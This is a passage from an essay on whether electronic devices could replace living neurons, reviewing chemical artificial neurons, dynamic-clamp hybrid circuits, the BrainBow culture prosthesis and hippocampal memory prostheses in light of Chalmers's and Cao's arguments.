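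Chemistry is harder to match because neurons signal with ions and molecules, while silicon uses electrons. Levi and Fujii (2016), in *Microfluidic Neurons, a New Way in Neuromorphic Engineering?*, tried to build a neuron that uses real ions. Two chambers hold potassium chloride solution at different strengths, and a membrane between them lets only positive ions through, which creates a voltage. Air pressure squeezes a valve to change that voltage and produce a "spike". The device uses one of the ions that neurons use, but it copies a neuron's behavior poorly. Its air pulses lasted 50 milliseconds or more, compared with about one millisecond for a living spike, and its bursts were five times slower than a neuron's. More seriously, an external controller triggers each spike, so the device doesn't respond to input as a neuron does. Levi and Fujii designed a chip on which it could stimulate living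 neurons, but they did not report testing it.

Other devices detect or release neurotransmitters. *Bioinspired Electrolyte-Gated Organic Synaptic Transistors* (2025) lists the three parts a full chemical neuron needs: a sensor for the incoming chemical, a memristor that sets the threshold, and a store of the chemical to release. Several groups have built some or all of these parts.

- In 2020 Keene and colleagues placed living cells that release dopamine next to an organic transistor. As *Bio‐Plausible Multimodal Learning with Emerging Neuromorphic Devices* (2024) explains, the dopamine reacted at the transistor's electrode and changed its state, giving it a kind of memory. This was a test on living cells, but the signal went only from the cells to the device. The cells, known as PC-12, come from a rat tumour and aren't neurons.
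- *Recent Progress in Artificial Neurons for Neuromodulation* (2024) describes a device from 2022 with a complete chain. A sensor detects a neurotransmitter, electronics process the signal, and a gel releases neurotransmitter in response.
- In *An Analogue Memristor Based on Conjugated Porous Polymer Composite for Artificial Synapse* (2026), a memristor controls a small heater, and the heat makes a gel release dopamine. A neuron releases its transmitter within about a millisecond of a spike, and a gel that first has to warm up is unlikely to keep pace.
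- Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Dopamine-Mediated Attenuation of OECT-Based Aqueous Artificial Chemical Synapses*, made an artificial synapse that works in water and responds more weakly when dopamine is present. This is closer to how dopamine often acts in the brain, where it adjusts the effect of other signals.

Apart from Keene's, these descriptions cover what the devices can do but give no measure of how closely they match any living neuron. None of the four has anything like the solid-state neuron's fit to a particular cell's voltage.

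### What neurons do besides spiking

Cao (2022), in *Multiple realizability and the spirit of functionalism*, argues that the difficulty is more than an engineering problem. She accepts the functionalist idea that what matters about a part is what it does, but she suspects that very few materials could do everything a neuron does.

Some of a neuron's activities don't involve spikes travelling down an axon. Nitric oxide, a gas, spreads through tissue and affects nearby cells whether or not they share a synapse. Cells also signal to each other with ATP, the molecule they use to carry energy, and with adenosine, which forms when ATP breaks down. A dendrite can produce a local spike that releases neurotransmitter from the dendrite itself and rarely affects the cell body. Neurons also grow and change their synapses. Cao counts a change in a neuron's own state as part of its output because it alters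 how the neuron will respond later.

A neuron's surroundings also affect how it behaves. Star-shaped glia called astrocytes release glutamate, a common neurotransmitter, which can synchronise neurons in slices of hippocampus. In living fruit flies, astrocytes directly control certain behaviours, such as the startle response. Blood vessels send signals to axons through nitric oxide. Glia also help keep neurons' overall activity within a stable range, and neurons die without them.

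Cao stresses that evolution didn't design these jobs separately. The brain uses the same molecules for metabolism and for signalling, so a replacement has to do several jobs at once with the same parts. A replacement heart is easier to make because the heart's main job is to pump blood. She illustrates the point with the brain's greyish-pink colour, which has no function at all. Yet there is probably no set of green materials that could do everything a brain does, so a green working copy of a brain is probably impossible, even though colour is irrelevant. Being made of living cells might be similar. (This differs from saying that life or metabolism is itself required for experience.)

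Her argument also raises a problem for the evidence from brain slices. Neurons in slices often show rhythms that rarely occur in intact animals, and neurons grown in dishes have unusual combinations of receptors because they receive different growth factors. A circuit that perfectly copied a neuron in a slice might therefore copy abnormal behaviour. A replacement chip would also have to supply the growth factors that the old cell gave its neighbours. Otherwise, the neighbours' receptors may slowly change, and a test lasting a few seconds would not detect the mismatch.

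### One neuron, channel by channel

The table lists ways a hippocampal neuron like the one Abu-Hassan's team modelled can receive signals and have effects, and shows whether the solid-state version copies them.

| Channel | Copied by the solid-state neuron? |
|---|---|
| **Inputs** | |
| Current reaching the cell body | Yes, for the currents tested |
| Neurotransmitter arriving at the dendrites | No |
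| Diffusing chemicals, such as nitric oxide and adenosine | No |
| Glutamate from astrocytes | No |
| Signals from blood vessels | No |
| **Outputs** | |
| Voltage at the cell body | Yes, on a stretched scale (94 per cent or better) |
| Timing of spikes | Partly (29 and 43 per cent coincidence) |
| Neurotransmitter released from the axon | No |
| Local release from the dendrites | No |
| Gradual slowing of its firing under steady current | Yes |
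| Lasting changes to its synapses and shape | No |

The rows aren't equally important, and some would be fairly easy to fix. Standard electronics could turn the circuit's spikes into stimulation for another cell, and equations like those of Khoyratee and colleagues could simulate the effects of a neurotransmitter once a sensor had detected it. The 2022 chemical device fills in parts of two rows that the solid-state neuron leaves blank, but only for the substances it can sense and release. Combining the two devices would give a more complete neuron, but it would still lack most of the slow and diffuse channels.

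### How much of this has to be copied

A functionalist can reply that much of the table has no bearing on experience. Someone who feels a headache for half a second doesn't grow new synapses in that time. Cao agrees that lasting changes may not matter over a few hundred milliseconds, but adds that faster changes help the system adapt and stay stable even over short periods.

Another reply is that brains tolerate a lot of disorder. People keep thinking even though neurons are noisy and molecules come and go. The philosopher Mazviita Chirimuuta, whom Cao quotes with approval, compares this to a tornado that keeps its spiral shape while the air in it constantly changes. The patterns that matter may exist at a larger scale than the single cell. If so, a device with imperfect spike timing could still be an adequate part. Cao doubts that such patterns can be separated from the biology, at least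 for the brain as a whole, though she is more optimistic about narrow abilities. Kenneth Aizawa and Carl Gillett similarly suggest that a difference in one part of a system can make up for a difference in another.

Chalmers can extend what he says about glia to nitric oxide and everything else on Cao's list. If something affects what the person is disposed to do, the surgeon has to replace it too. Adenosine, for example, makes people sleepy, and coffee keeps them awake by blocking its receptors. A patient whose chips didn't respond to adenosine would no longer react to coffee in the usual way, and so would not be a functional isomorph.

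Every addition to the organisation is one more thing silicon has to do. This doesn't contradict the principle of organisational invariance, which covers only isomorphs, and Cao says her argument is compatible with it. She and Chalmers disagree mainly about how many materials could have the right organisation, which is a question for chemists and engineers as much as philosophers.

How hard it is to copy a neuron depends on the level of detail the copy must match. *From Simulating to Duplicating the Brain* proposes that a device can count as a duplicate only relative to a scientific model of the original. It must have the measurable properties that the model specifies and work by the causal processes that the model describes. An analogue circuit might duplicate a neuron under a model that includes only voltages and currents, but not under one that specifies sodium ions crossing a membrane.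 The paper treats an artificial heart as a duplicate, although it isn't made of heart tissue. But the effects an artificial heart must reproduce are well known, while there is no agreed model of which properties of a neuron matter for experience. Chalmers's standard avoids this problem by relying on behaviour, which is reasonable if one already accepts his arguments that experience follows function.

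The same paper quotes an objection from Chirimuuta (2024), who thinks that anything with exactly a neuron's inputs and outputs would be close to a duplicate of the neuron, and well beyond Chalmers's electronics. The solid-state neuron counts somewhat against her on voltage, since transistors can follow a cell's voltage quite closely without sharing any of its materials. Her case is stronger on chemistry, at least where the device meets living tissue, because a living cell with dopamine receptors needs actual dopamine or something very like it, rather than a simulated value.

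Inside a fully replaced region, though, a number might be enough, because only other chips would need to respond to it. It is still unclear how much detail the calculation would need. Cao points out that simulating even one interaction between two proteins for less than a millisecond takes an enormous amount of computing, so a simulation of everything in the cell might never fit in the available space or run fast enough. Abu-Hassan and colleagues needed only eight equations to follow the hippocampal neuron's voltage, and none of them described a protein. But those equations cover only the voltage rows of the table, and nobody knows how many more the other rows would need.

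## Electronic neurons and networks wired into living circuits

Neuroscientists have been connecting artificial neurons to living ones since the early 1990s, mostly to learn how living circuits work. In these experiments the artificial neuron has to affect real neighbours, which is the half of local function that the tests of the solid-state neuron left out. But the experimenters usually added a neuron to a circuit that kept its own cells. A European project called BrainBow came closer to replacement by using electronics in place of a whole population of rat neurons in a dish, though the electronics did a much simpler job than the cells had done.

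### The dynamic clamp

Experiments that link single neurons mostly use the dynamic clamp, which gives a living cell the electrical effect of ion channels it doesn't have. An electrode inside the neuron connects it to a computer or an analogue circuit, which repeats four steps.

1. It reads the neuron's voltage, V.
2. It calculates the current that the simulated channels would carry at that voltage, I = g(V − E). As in the Hodgkin-Huxley equations, g is the conductance and E the voltage at which the current stops.
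3. It passes that current through the electrode. (A positive I means positive charge leaving the cell, which lowers the voltage.)
4. It returns to the first step, because the current has changed V.

Suppose the simulated channels belong to an inhibitory synapse with a conductance of 10 nanosiemens and an E of −80 millivolts. If the cell is at −60 millivolts, V − E is 20 millivolts and the current is 200 picoamperes. The current falls to 100 picoamperes when the cell reaches −70 millivolts, and would be zero at −80.

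Injecting a fixed 200 picoamperes would be simpler, but the cell would respond differently. If a cell rests at −60 millivolts and has a leak conductance of 10 nanosiemens, the fixed current pulls it down to −80 millivolts, while the simulated channels pull it only to −70, where they balance the leak. The simulated channels also make the cell less sensitive to its other inputs, because incoming current can leave through them as well as through the leak. An excitatory current of 100 picoamperes raises the voltage by 10 millivolts in the cell with the fixed current, but by only 5 in the cell with the simulated channels. Channels at a real synapse have this effect too, so a device that injected fixed currents would get the local function wrong even if it changed a resting cell's voltage by the right amount.

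To connect a model neuron to a living one, the computer makes the conductance depend on the model's voltage. Pinto, Varona and colleagues (2000), in *Synchronous Behavior of Two Coupled Electronic Neurons*, use the rule

s = tanh[(V_pre − V_th)/V_slope]

where V_pre is the voltage of the sending neuron and s is the fraction of the synapse's channels that open if that voltage holds steady. They set the threshold, V_th, at −50 millivolts and V_slope at 10. At or below −50 the synapse stays shut, and at −40 it opens to 76 per cent of its maximum. The current into the receiving cell is then g × s × (V − E). For signals in the other direction, the computer reads the living cell's voltage and adds a synaptic current to the model's equations.

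A model neuron connected this way delivers the current that a neurotransmitter would have produced, but releases no neurotransmitter. The current enters at the electrode, whereas real synapses are mostly out on the dendrites. The method therefore reproduces the electrical part of a neuron's output but none of the chemical entries in the solid-state neuron's table.

The loop has to run quickly and on schedule. *Slow Noise in the Period of a Biological Oscillator Underlies Gradual Trends* describes a system that completes it 10,000 times a second, or about ten times during a one-millisecond spike. Amaducci, Reyes-Sanchez and colleagues (2019), in *RTHybrid*, explain that each step must happen in its time slot, but ordinary operating systems can interrupt a program at any moment. They ran a test loop 20,000 times a second on computers they had deliberately overloaded. Standard Linux missed the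 50-microsecond deadline unless they reserved a processor core for the task, while the real-time versions met it. Their software lets a laboratory build hybrid circuits with an ordinary desktop computer, and they tested it on crab neurons.

The dynamic clamp requires an electrode through the membrane of each living cell in the circuit, which limits its use. Vassanelli and Mahmud (2016), in *Trends and Challenges in Neuroengineering*, call it the first big step towards joining neurons with devices, but consider it unsuitable for long experiments or large networks. It could test one or a few replacements, but not a series long enough to bear on Chalmers's argument.

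### Extra neurons in rhythm circuits

In the inferior olive, a part of the brain stem, the voltages of many neurons rise and fall together. Yarom (1991), in *Rhythmogenesis in a hybrid system*, connected one living olivary neuron, in a slice of tissue, to four electronic oscillators. A pulse to a single oscillator produced an oscillation that died away, but when Yarom linked the four, one pulse could start an oscillation that kept going. When the neuron was connected to them in both directions, either a pulse to one of the oscillators or a spike of calcium current in the neuron could start a lasting rhythm. The rhythm settled most readily at 5.2 cycles a second, whatever the settings of the electronics, which suggests that the electronics did not determine its speed.

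The oscillators acted as neighbouring olivary neurons, but Yarom added them to whatever neighbours the cell still had in the slice. They were also nothing like copies of neurons. Each could produce only a damped oscillation, yet it helped sustain a group rhythm, so a group rhythm is weak evidence that each member has the right local function.

In *Hybrid Circuits of Interacting Computer Model and Biological Neurons* (1992), Renaud-LeMasson, LeMasson and colleagues used a more realistic artificial neuron and a better-understood circuit. The circuit is in the stomatogastric ganglion, a small cluster of neurons that controls the stomach muscles of crabs and lobsters. About a dozen cells produce its pyloric rhythm, and neuroscientists know which of them connect to which. One of them, the lateral pyloric (LP) neuron, takes turns firing with a pair called the PD neurons because each side inhibits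 the other.

The team built a model LP neuron from Hodgkin-Huxley equations for six kinds of channel, using measurements from crabs. The model ran on a signal-processing board inside a Macintosh, which updated the voltages every 0.7 milliseconds and could connect the model to at most two living cells. They joined it to a living PD neuron with inhibitory synapses in both directions, then adjusted it until it fired at the same point in the cycle as the living LP neuron.

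That comparison was possible only because the living LP neuron was still there. The team had added a second LP neuron to a circuit that normally has one. In Moravec's terms, they had reached the stage where the surgeon checks the simulation against the tissue, but had not pressed the button. Silencing the living cell would have turned the experiment into a replacement, which may well have been feasible. Ten years earlier, a study of the same ganglion co-written by Eve Marder, one of the team, had relied on selectively inactivating identified neurons. But the team wanted a neuron whose every property they could control, so that they could change one property and watch what happened to the circuit, rather than a replacement for the living cell.

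For example, increasing one of the model's currents, i_h, which switches on when a cell's voltage is low, made the model fire more spikes in each burst. The model then inhibited the PD neuron for longer, which delayed that neuron's next burst and slowed the whole cycle. The model also began to fire later than the living LP neuron it had previously matched. One wrong channel setting in one artificial cell therefore changed the timing of the living circuit, as a poor replacement would. This also shows that the circuit can expose some errors in a copy, at least when the rest of the circuit is small.

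In another experiment, the team connected the model to two living neurons of different types. Each spike from the model briefly lowered the voltage of both cells, and these dips grew during a burst, though probably for different reasons. One cell's voltage was rising, which increased the current through the simulated synapse. The other cell probably had fewer and fewer of its own channels open, so a given current changed its voltage more. The effect of a spike therefore depended on the state of the receiving cell as well as on the model. Simulating a conductance has the advantage that the designer doesn't have to predict how each neighbour will respond. This dependence also means that the result of testing local function on one neighbour may not hold for another.

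Pinto and colleagues used a simpler model of the neuron. Lobster neurons isolated from the rest of the ganglion fire irregular bursts, but recordings suggest that only three to five variables are active in producing them. The team therefore built electronic neurons from standard amplifiers that solve four equations. One variable represents the voltage, another represents fast currents, and the other two represent slow processes, such as the movement of calcium between stores inside the cell. An adjustable amplifier reshapes the output to resemble the voltage of the living cell the experimenters want to match.

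These electronic neurons are chaotic in the mathematical sense that tiny differences between two copies grow until their behaviour no longer matches. The components' values also vary by about 5 per cent. No copy of a chaotic cell could match the original spike by spike if both ran alone, so a fairer test than exact timing is whether the copy has the same range of behaviour and changes behaviour under the same conditions.

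Pinto and colleagues connected two electronic neurons so that a current proportional to their voltage difference flowed between them, and varied the strength of the connection from −1 to 1. Negative connections push the voltages apart. They don't occur in nature, but the team had created them between living neurons with an electronic device. With a connection near zero, the two neurons burst independently. At 0.2 most bursts coincided, though they remained irregular. From 0.3 the bursts became regular, and from 0.8 every burst and spike coincided but the pattern was chaotic again. Under negative connections the neurons burst alternately. In earlier experiments, two living lobster neurons had changed in a similar way from alternating to firing together, and the team calls the agreement excellent but qualitative. They had tested far fewer connection strengths in the living pair, so they could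 not check the finer details.

The same paper briefly reports a mixed pair, in which an electronic neuron was connected to a living one rather than replacing a particular cell. *Interacting biological and electronic neurons generate realistic oscillatory rhythms* (Szucs, Varona and colleagues, 2000) showed that a mixed circuit could produce a lifelike rhythm. A lifelike rhythm doesn't show whether an electronic neuron has taken over a missing cell's work, since the circuit used by Renaud-LeMasson and colleagues kept its rhythm with an extra neuron attached.

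Later work has made the matching easier to automate. Reyes-Sanchez, Amaducci and colleagues (2023), in *Automatized offline and online exploration to achieve a target dynamics*, wrote software that matches a model neuron to the pace and voltage range of a living crab neuron, then searches for the synapse settings that produce a chosen relationship between the two. In their example, which they tried with three models of different complexity, the delay from the living neuron's first spike to the model's first spike had to increase linearly with the length of the cycle. Testing every combination of settings could take one or two days, or two to three hours on a computing cluster, and the living tissue may not last that long, so they ran those searches on recordings. For two-way connections they used a genetic algorithm, which tries a few settings, keeps the best and varies them.

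A recording can show how a model responds to a living cell, but it can't show how the cell would respond to the model. Equivalent local function requires both responses. The software also searches for settings that make the pair behave well together, which it could find without making the model a copy of any cell. As in the earlier crustacean experiments, the living neuron stays in the circuit, connected to the model.

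### A thalamus built partly from equations

The thalamus passes signals from the senses to the cortex. How faithfully it does so depends on how awake the animal is. Its relay neurons excite cells in a neighbouring layer, the reticular nucleus, which inhibit them in return. In *Feedback inhibition controls spike transfer in hybrid thalamic circuits*, Le Masson and colleagues (2002) rebuilt this loop from living and artificial parts and fed it simulated signals from the retina.

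They found that the inhibitory feedback had a critical strength. Above it, the circuit tended to oscillate, and the relay neurons' output stopped following the signals from the simulated retina. This would have cut the cortex off from the eye, as happens in sleep. Weaker feedback made the output follow the input more closely, and so did noradrenaline, a chemical the brain releases during arousal. The living cells could already respond to noradrenaline, whereas an artificial relay neuron would need a sensor and a further equation.

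*Exploring spike transfer through the thalamus*, a later article from 2004, describes the construction in more detail. The experimenters used the dynamic clamp to connect a living thalamic neuron to "neurons" made of silicon or software, including artificial reticular cells. They added these artificial cells to build a circuit around the living neuron, rather than replacing cells in a working circuit. The simulated retina is closer to a substitute, because a slice of thalamus has no eye attached, but it supplies made-up input and doesn't take over from a retina that was sending signals a moment earlier.

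If someone installed artificial reticular cells in a person and the feedback was too strong, the person might stop seeing. A biological naturalist couldn't use this as evidence that silicon lacks experience, because the chips would have blocked the signals on their way to the cortex, and living cells with the same fault would have done so too.

Relay neurons in a slice also lack most of the input they normally receive from the cortex. *Corticothalamic Synaptic Noise as a Mechanism for Selective Attention in Thalamic Neurons* describes experiments that replaced this input by injecting the combined effect of thousands of simulated cortical synapses. The fluctuating background changed how readily the neurons fired in bursts and how they converted input into output. In *Cortically-Controlled Population Stochastic Facilitation as a Plausible Substrate for Guiding Sensory Transfer*, Béhuret, Deleuze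 and colleagues (2013) built a larger hybrid pathway from retina to cortex, in which they could control how much of this background activity the thalamic cells shared.

These results make Cao's worry about brain slices more concrete. A chip modeled on a relay neuron in a quiet slice would reproduce how the neuron behaves without the cortex, and might be wrong once the cortex was back. An engineer could partly correct for this by using the dynamic clamp to simulate the missing background while recording the cell to be copied. This would help only with electrical input, and only as far as the simulated background resembled the real one.

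### BrainBow: standing in for a population

The BrainBow project (2012–2015) worked with whole populations of neurons. *In vitro large-scale experimental and theoretical studies* (Bonifazi, Difato and colleagues, 2013) set out the plan for an artificial network that could replace a damaged part of a living one. *A Neuromorphic Prosthesis to Restore Communication in Neuronal Networks* (Buccelli, Bornat and colleagues, 2019) reported the results.

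The team grew cortical neurons from rat embryos on a plate of electrodes. A silicone mask kept the cell bodies in two separate groups but let their fibres grow between the groups through narrow channels. Cultured neurons like these tend to fire in network bursts, in which a large part of the population spikes within a short time and then goes quiet. Activity in the two groups was strongly correlated while the fibres were intact. After the team cut the fibres with a laser, both groups kept bursting, but the correlation fell to zero.

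In the bridging experiments, the chip needed less than a millisecond of processing to turn a burst on one side into a pulse of current on the other. The correlation between the two sides partly returned with the bridge on, then fell back to zero when the team turned it off again. This showed that the culture had not repaired itself in the meantime and that the pulses had not caused a lasting recovery.

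In the other experiments, the chip also ran an artificial network that stood in for one of the two populations. Chiappalone and colleagues describe a typical exchange in which the living culture produced a burst and the chip responded by stimulating ten excitatory neurons in the artificial network. This could set off an artificial burst, which sent a pulse to the living cells. The artificial network could also burst first and trigger the living one. Sometimes the living culture's response had little effect because the artificial network had burst too recently to do so again. This recovery period kept the two networks from constantly stimulating each other. The correlation was again partly restored while the device ran.

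Unusually, electronics in this experiment took over a function that cells could no longer perform. The laser had prevented one population from influencing the other, and the artificial network supplied an influence in its place. The experiment therefore meets the condition of substitution, although the substitute was crude.

The connection between the living and artificial sides conveyed only that a burst had occurred and when, whereas the original fibres had carried the separate spikes of many neurons. For example, one burst might start at the left edge of a population and recruit half its cells, while another starts on the right and recruits nearly all of them. If both cross the detection threshold, the device sends the same pulse for each. Living fibres would have delivered two different patterns, and the cells on the other side could have responded differently to them. The artificial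 neurons were also abstract models that, unlike the LP neuron on the Macintosh, ignored individual ion channels.

Correlation is a weak test of whether communication was restored. Stimulating both populations together at a fixed rhythm would also make their bursts coincide, without any communication between them. BrainBow's device does more than this, because its pulses depend on the living cells' recent activity. But the correlation doesn't show how much of the original communication returned, and even by this measure the recovery was incomplete.

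BrainBow also replaced a population all at once. The artificial neurons exchanged signals directly inside the chip, as they do inside Chalmers's growing silicon region. But no population was ever part living and part artificial, so the experiment had no intermediate case like Joe's. And because the living neurons were in a dish, nobody's experience depended on them.

*Closed-loop control of a modular neuromorphic biohybrid* (2018) reports a related experiment that connected a hardware network to a living culture. Controlling the activity of one module affected a downstream region, even though few connections linked the two. An experimenter who checked only a device's immediate neighbours could therefore miss some of its effects. Errors in a replaced region might also spread to parts of the brain that the surgeon hadn't touched.

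### Sending patterns with light

A device that sends a single pulse can't convey to a living network which artificial neurons fired. Mosbacher, Khoyratee and colleagues used light to send more detail in *Toward neuroprosthetic real-time communication from in silico to biological neuronal network* (2020). They infected cultured neurons with a virus carrying the gene for a light-sensitive ion channel, so that blue light made the cells fire. About 70 per cent of the neurons produced the channel.

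The artificial network had 100 neurons, 80 excitatory and 20 inhibitory. The team tuned it so that its bursts resembled those of living cultures in length, frequency and number of participating cells. They assigned 64 of the excitatory neurons to the squares of an eight-by-eight grid. Whenever enough of these neurons fired together, a modified video projector shone the grid onto the culture, lighting only the squares whose neurons had fired. Such a grid has 2⁶⁴ possible patterns, or about 18 billion billion, compared with BrainBow's one kind of pulse.

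To test whether the pattern was transmitted, the team checked whether similar images produced similar responses. They measured the similarity of two images by dividing the number of squares lit in both by the number lit in at least one. If two images each have 30 lit squares and share 20 of them, 40 squares are lit in at least one, so the similarity is 20/40, or 0.5. They also measured the similarity of the culture's responses, and used the correlation between the two sets of scores as their measure of the information transmitted. They chose this simple measure because a session of 11 to 40 minutes was too short to repeat each pattern often enough for the standard measures.

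In 12 sessions, the amount transmitted varied with the conditions. It could be high when the artificial network's bursts drove those of the culture and suppressed its spontaneous ones, and when stronger images caused proportionally stronger responses. Otherwise, the living network's own activity interfered. This limits what the result shows about replacement, because a neuron in a working brain has to influence neighbours that are also receiving signals from elsewhere, and it may not dominate them.

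The light patterns were also coarse in space and time. The grid was about 0.8 millimetres across, so each square was roughly a tenth of a millimetre wide, several times the width of a neuron's cell body. Each image flashed five times over 310 milliseconds, about 300 times the duration of a spike. It could show which artificial neurons had fired, but not in what order.

The experiment added an input to an intact culture without replacing any cells, and signals went only from the artificial network to the living one. Mosbacher and colleagues see it as a step towards small networks that could stand in for injured circuits, and they left most of the chip's capacity free for a return path from the living network. A device that combined detailed patterns in both directions with BrainBow's severed population would be a better substitute than either system, but they did not build one.

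### When silicon surrounds the living cells

Vassanelli and Mahmud define a "neurobiohybrid" as any system in which at least one neuron and one device exchange information, in one direction or both. The definition covers everything described above, as well as brain stimulators, cochlear implants, and cultures that researchers use as processors. These cultures closely resemble BrainBow, but with the roles of the neurons and the electronics reversed.

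In one example, researchers grew separated neurons on an electrode array and connected them to a robot. Software turned information from the robot into stimulation for the neurons, and turned the neurons' spikes into commands for the robot. The living cells did the processing in between, while the silicon supplied the input and carried out the output. The equivalent in a person would be replacing the sense organs and muscles while leaving the brain as it was.

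Nobody had replaced a neuron with a device, so even a very skilful robot would show only what living neurons can do in an unusual body, not whether silicon could replace them. The culture has also lost the organisation it had in the animal. When experimenters separate neurons and put them on a chip, the cells reconnect, but Vassanelli and Mahmud note that the resulting network is more random than the original.

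BrainBow's cultures had the same history, so its artificial network stood in for a population that had formed its connections in the dish. A functionalist needn't object, since even a new and random network has a functional organisation that a device could preserve. An experimenter could attempt gradual replacement on a small scale with a culture that drives a robot, by silencing the living neurons a few at a time, substituting artificial ones and watching whether the robot's behaviour changed. This would test whether the artificial neurons had the right local function, but it would be a poor test of what happens to experience, because few people are confident that such a culture has any.

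## Prostheses that stand in for brain tissue in animals

In a living animal, experimenters can test whether a device restores a brain function, such as memory of which lever the animal pressed. The best-developed device is the hippocampal prosthesis, which Theodore Berger, Robert Hampson, Sam Deadwyler and their colleagues tested in rats and monkeys, and later in people. It predicts how a group of neurons should fire and stimulates them to fire that way.

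The brain needs the hippocampus, which lies deep in the temporal lobe, to form lasting memories of events. Signals pass through its dentate gyrus, CA3 and CA1 regions in turn. According to the review *Advances in neuroprostheses*, CA3's cells are connected to one another, which helps them complete a pattern from a fragment, while CA1 combines CA3's signals with others from the neighbouring entorhinal cortex and sends the result onward.

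If signals no longer get from CA3 to CA1 properly, the prosthesis takes over in three steps.

1. Electrodes in CA3 record spikes.
2. A computer calculates the spikes that CA1 should produce in response.
3. Electrodes in CA1 deliver electrical pulses in that pattern.

The second step makes this harder than building an artificial ear or arm. As *Extraction and restoration of hippocampal spatial memories with non-linear dynamical modeling* explains, a sensory or motor prosthesis connects the brain to the outside world, but this device has to convert one set of brain signals into another. Repeating CA3's pattern in CA1 would be wrong, because CA1 normally responds to that pattern with a different one.

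### Predicting one region from another

Hsiao, Song and Berger (2013), in *Nonlinear dynamical model based control of in vitro hippocampal output*, give the basic equation for one input, x, and one output, y:

y(n) = k₀ + Σ k₁(m) x(n − m) + Σ Σ k₂(m₁, m₂) x(n − m₁) x(n − m₂) + …

Here n is the present moment and m counts steps back from it. The number k₀ is the output when there is no input. Each k₁ gives the effect of a single pulse that arrived m steps ago, and each k₂ gives the extra effect of a particular pair of pulses.

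Suppose one pulse alone produces a response of 1.0, and a pulse one step earlier leaves an effect of 0.2. Adding them predicts a response of 1.2. If the tissue responds with 1.5, the k₂ terms for that pair supply the missing 0.3. Real synapses often respond more strongly to a second pulse when it closely follows the first.

In the animal experiments, each recording site in CA1 has its own set of these terms for all the sites in CA3, so engineers call this a multi-input, multi-output (MIMO) model. Fitting it directly would take far too much data. If the model covers the past 500 time steps, k₂ has 250,000 entries for just one input and one output. The team instead builds each k from a few standard curves called Laguerre functions. With three curves, nine numbers are enough to describe k₂.

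The solid-state neuron described earlier has a group of transistors for each type of ion channel. The MIMO model has no parts that correspond to channels or synapses, because it only describes how one region's output depends on another's. Even a perfect model would therefore lose the internal organisation of the tissue it replaced. This matters less if a coarse description can determine everything the brain is disposed to do, which Chalmers thinks is possible. If it can't, Searle's worry about chips that copy only certain inputs and outputs could apply to the model.

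Hsiao and colleagues tested the approach on slices of rat hippocampus, aiming eventually to bypass a damaged CA3. They sent 1,200 pulses into each slice at random intervals and fitted a model that predicted CA1's response from that of the dentate gyrus. They then measured how CA1 responded when they stimulated its input fibres directly. From these measurements, they calculated how strong each pulse had to be to produce the predicted response. When they delivered those pulses, CA1 responded much as it had when the signals came through the intact pathway.

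This is unusually direct evidence about local function, since it compares the device's effect on the next region with that of the original tissue. But the team measured field potentials, which combine the voltages of many cells. Different groups of CA1 cells could produce the same reading, and the rest of the brain might respond differently to each group.

### A memory task for rats

*Donor/recipient enhancement of memory in rat hippocampus* (Deadwyler, Berger and colleagues, 2013) describes the task that the group used with living rats. One of two levers appears and the rat presses it. The rat then waits, usually for up to 30 seconds, and pokes its nose into a sensor on the opposite wall. Both levers then appear, and the rat gets a drop of water for pressing the one it did not press before. It only has to remember "left" or "right", so guessing would be correct half the time.

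Each hippocampus contained 16 fine wires, eight in CA3 and eight in CA1. The researchers found that a pattern of firing during the first press, which they call a strong code, tended to come before a correct choice. To check this, they had the computer lengthen the delay to between 40 and 60 seconds whenever the model detected a strong code. The rats did better on these trials than on trials with equally long delays that were not triggered by a strong code. The model had evidently detected something related to the rats' memory.

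The researchers then produced the strong code artificially. About 50 milliseconds after detecting the input from CA3, the device began sending pulses to CA1, for up to three seconds. Nine trained, undrugged rats chose correctly more often with this stimulation. Delivering the same pulses three seconds late had no significant effect, and stimulation from a model with scrambled coefficients sometimes made performance worse. The benefit therefore depended on the pattern of the pulses and their timing.

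The pathway still worked in these rats, so the device was coupled to it rather than replacing it. In *A cortical neural prosthesis for restoring and enhancing memory*, Berger, Hampson and colleagues (2011) came closer to replacement by infusing the hippocampus with a drug that interferes with synaptic transmission. The drug impaired the rats' memory, and stimulating CA1 with strong codes restored their performance.

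The drug, MK-801, blocks one type of receptor for the neurotransmitter glutamate, but other receptors, which carry much of the fast signalling between cells, can still work. The drug therefore disrupted the pathway without cutting it off, so the experiment only partly meets the condition of substitution.

The device also replaces less than the term "hippocampal prosthesis" suggests. It calculates what CA1 should do, which is normally done by the synapses from CA3 and the CA1 cells that sum their signals. But the living CA1 cells still produce the spikes that go to the rest of the brain, so Ramirez-Zamora, Giordano and colleagues (2018), in *Evolving Applications, Technological Challenges and Future Opportunities in Neuromodulation*, describe the device as a bypass. If CA1 died, the device would have nothing to stimulate. The later paper *Patterned Hippocampal Stimulation Facilitates Memory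 in Patients* acknowledges this problem and argues that a true prosthesis must replace the output of the hippocampus as well as bypass the damage.

### Why better than normal is a bad sign

A device that improves a healthy rat's memory is good news for medicine, but it doesn't have the same local function as the tissue. Deadwyler and colleagues explain that the device could deliver a strong code on trials when CA3 had not produced one. An exact copy of the pathway would have passed on the weak signal, leaving the rat as likely to make a mistake as before. With such a device, Chalmers's patient would start to remember things they would otherwise have forgotten, and would no longer be a functional isomorph of their former self.

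The device also differs from the tissue in unintended ways. Each side of a rat's brain has several hundred thousand CA1 neurons, and the device stimulates them at eight places. A pulse from a wire excites whichever cells and fibres are nearby, while a real synapse affects one cell. The model's inputs come only from CA3, though CA1 also receives input from the entorhinal cortex. The device's delay is 50 milliseconds, while a signal normally crosses from CA3 to CA1 in a few milliseconds. Mo, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Integrating neural decoding, memristive materials, and adaptive control frameworks*, put the hippocampus's theta rhythm at four to eight cycles a second, so a 50-millisecond delay is between a fifth and two-fifths of a cycle. They say that engineers who want to stimulate at a chosen point in the cycle typically aim for a delay of 10 to 20 milliseconds.

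The donor experiment by Deadwyler and colleagues offers a clue to how such a crude signal can help. They paired an experienced rat, the donor, with a recipient that had never had to remember a lever for more than a few seconds. The two rats worked in separate chambers but saw the same lever at about the same time. When the donor's hippocampus produced a strong code, the device sent the corresponding pattern to the recipient's CA1. The recipient then faced an unfamiliar delay of 8, 12 or 16 seconds, and did better than on trials with the same delays but no stimulation.

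Two rats don't have matching sets of neurons, and the wires can't have reached the same cells in both, so the stimulation can't have worked by restoring the spikes that particular neurons in the recipient would have fired. Much coarser stimulation seems to be enough, at least when the animal only has to remember one of two levers. This gives some support to the view that the important patterns exist at a larger scale than the single cell. It also means that success on a memory test is weak evidence that a device has copied the cells.

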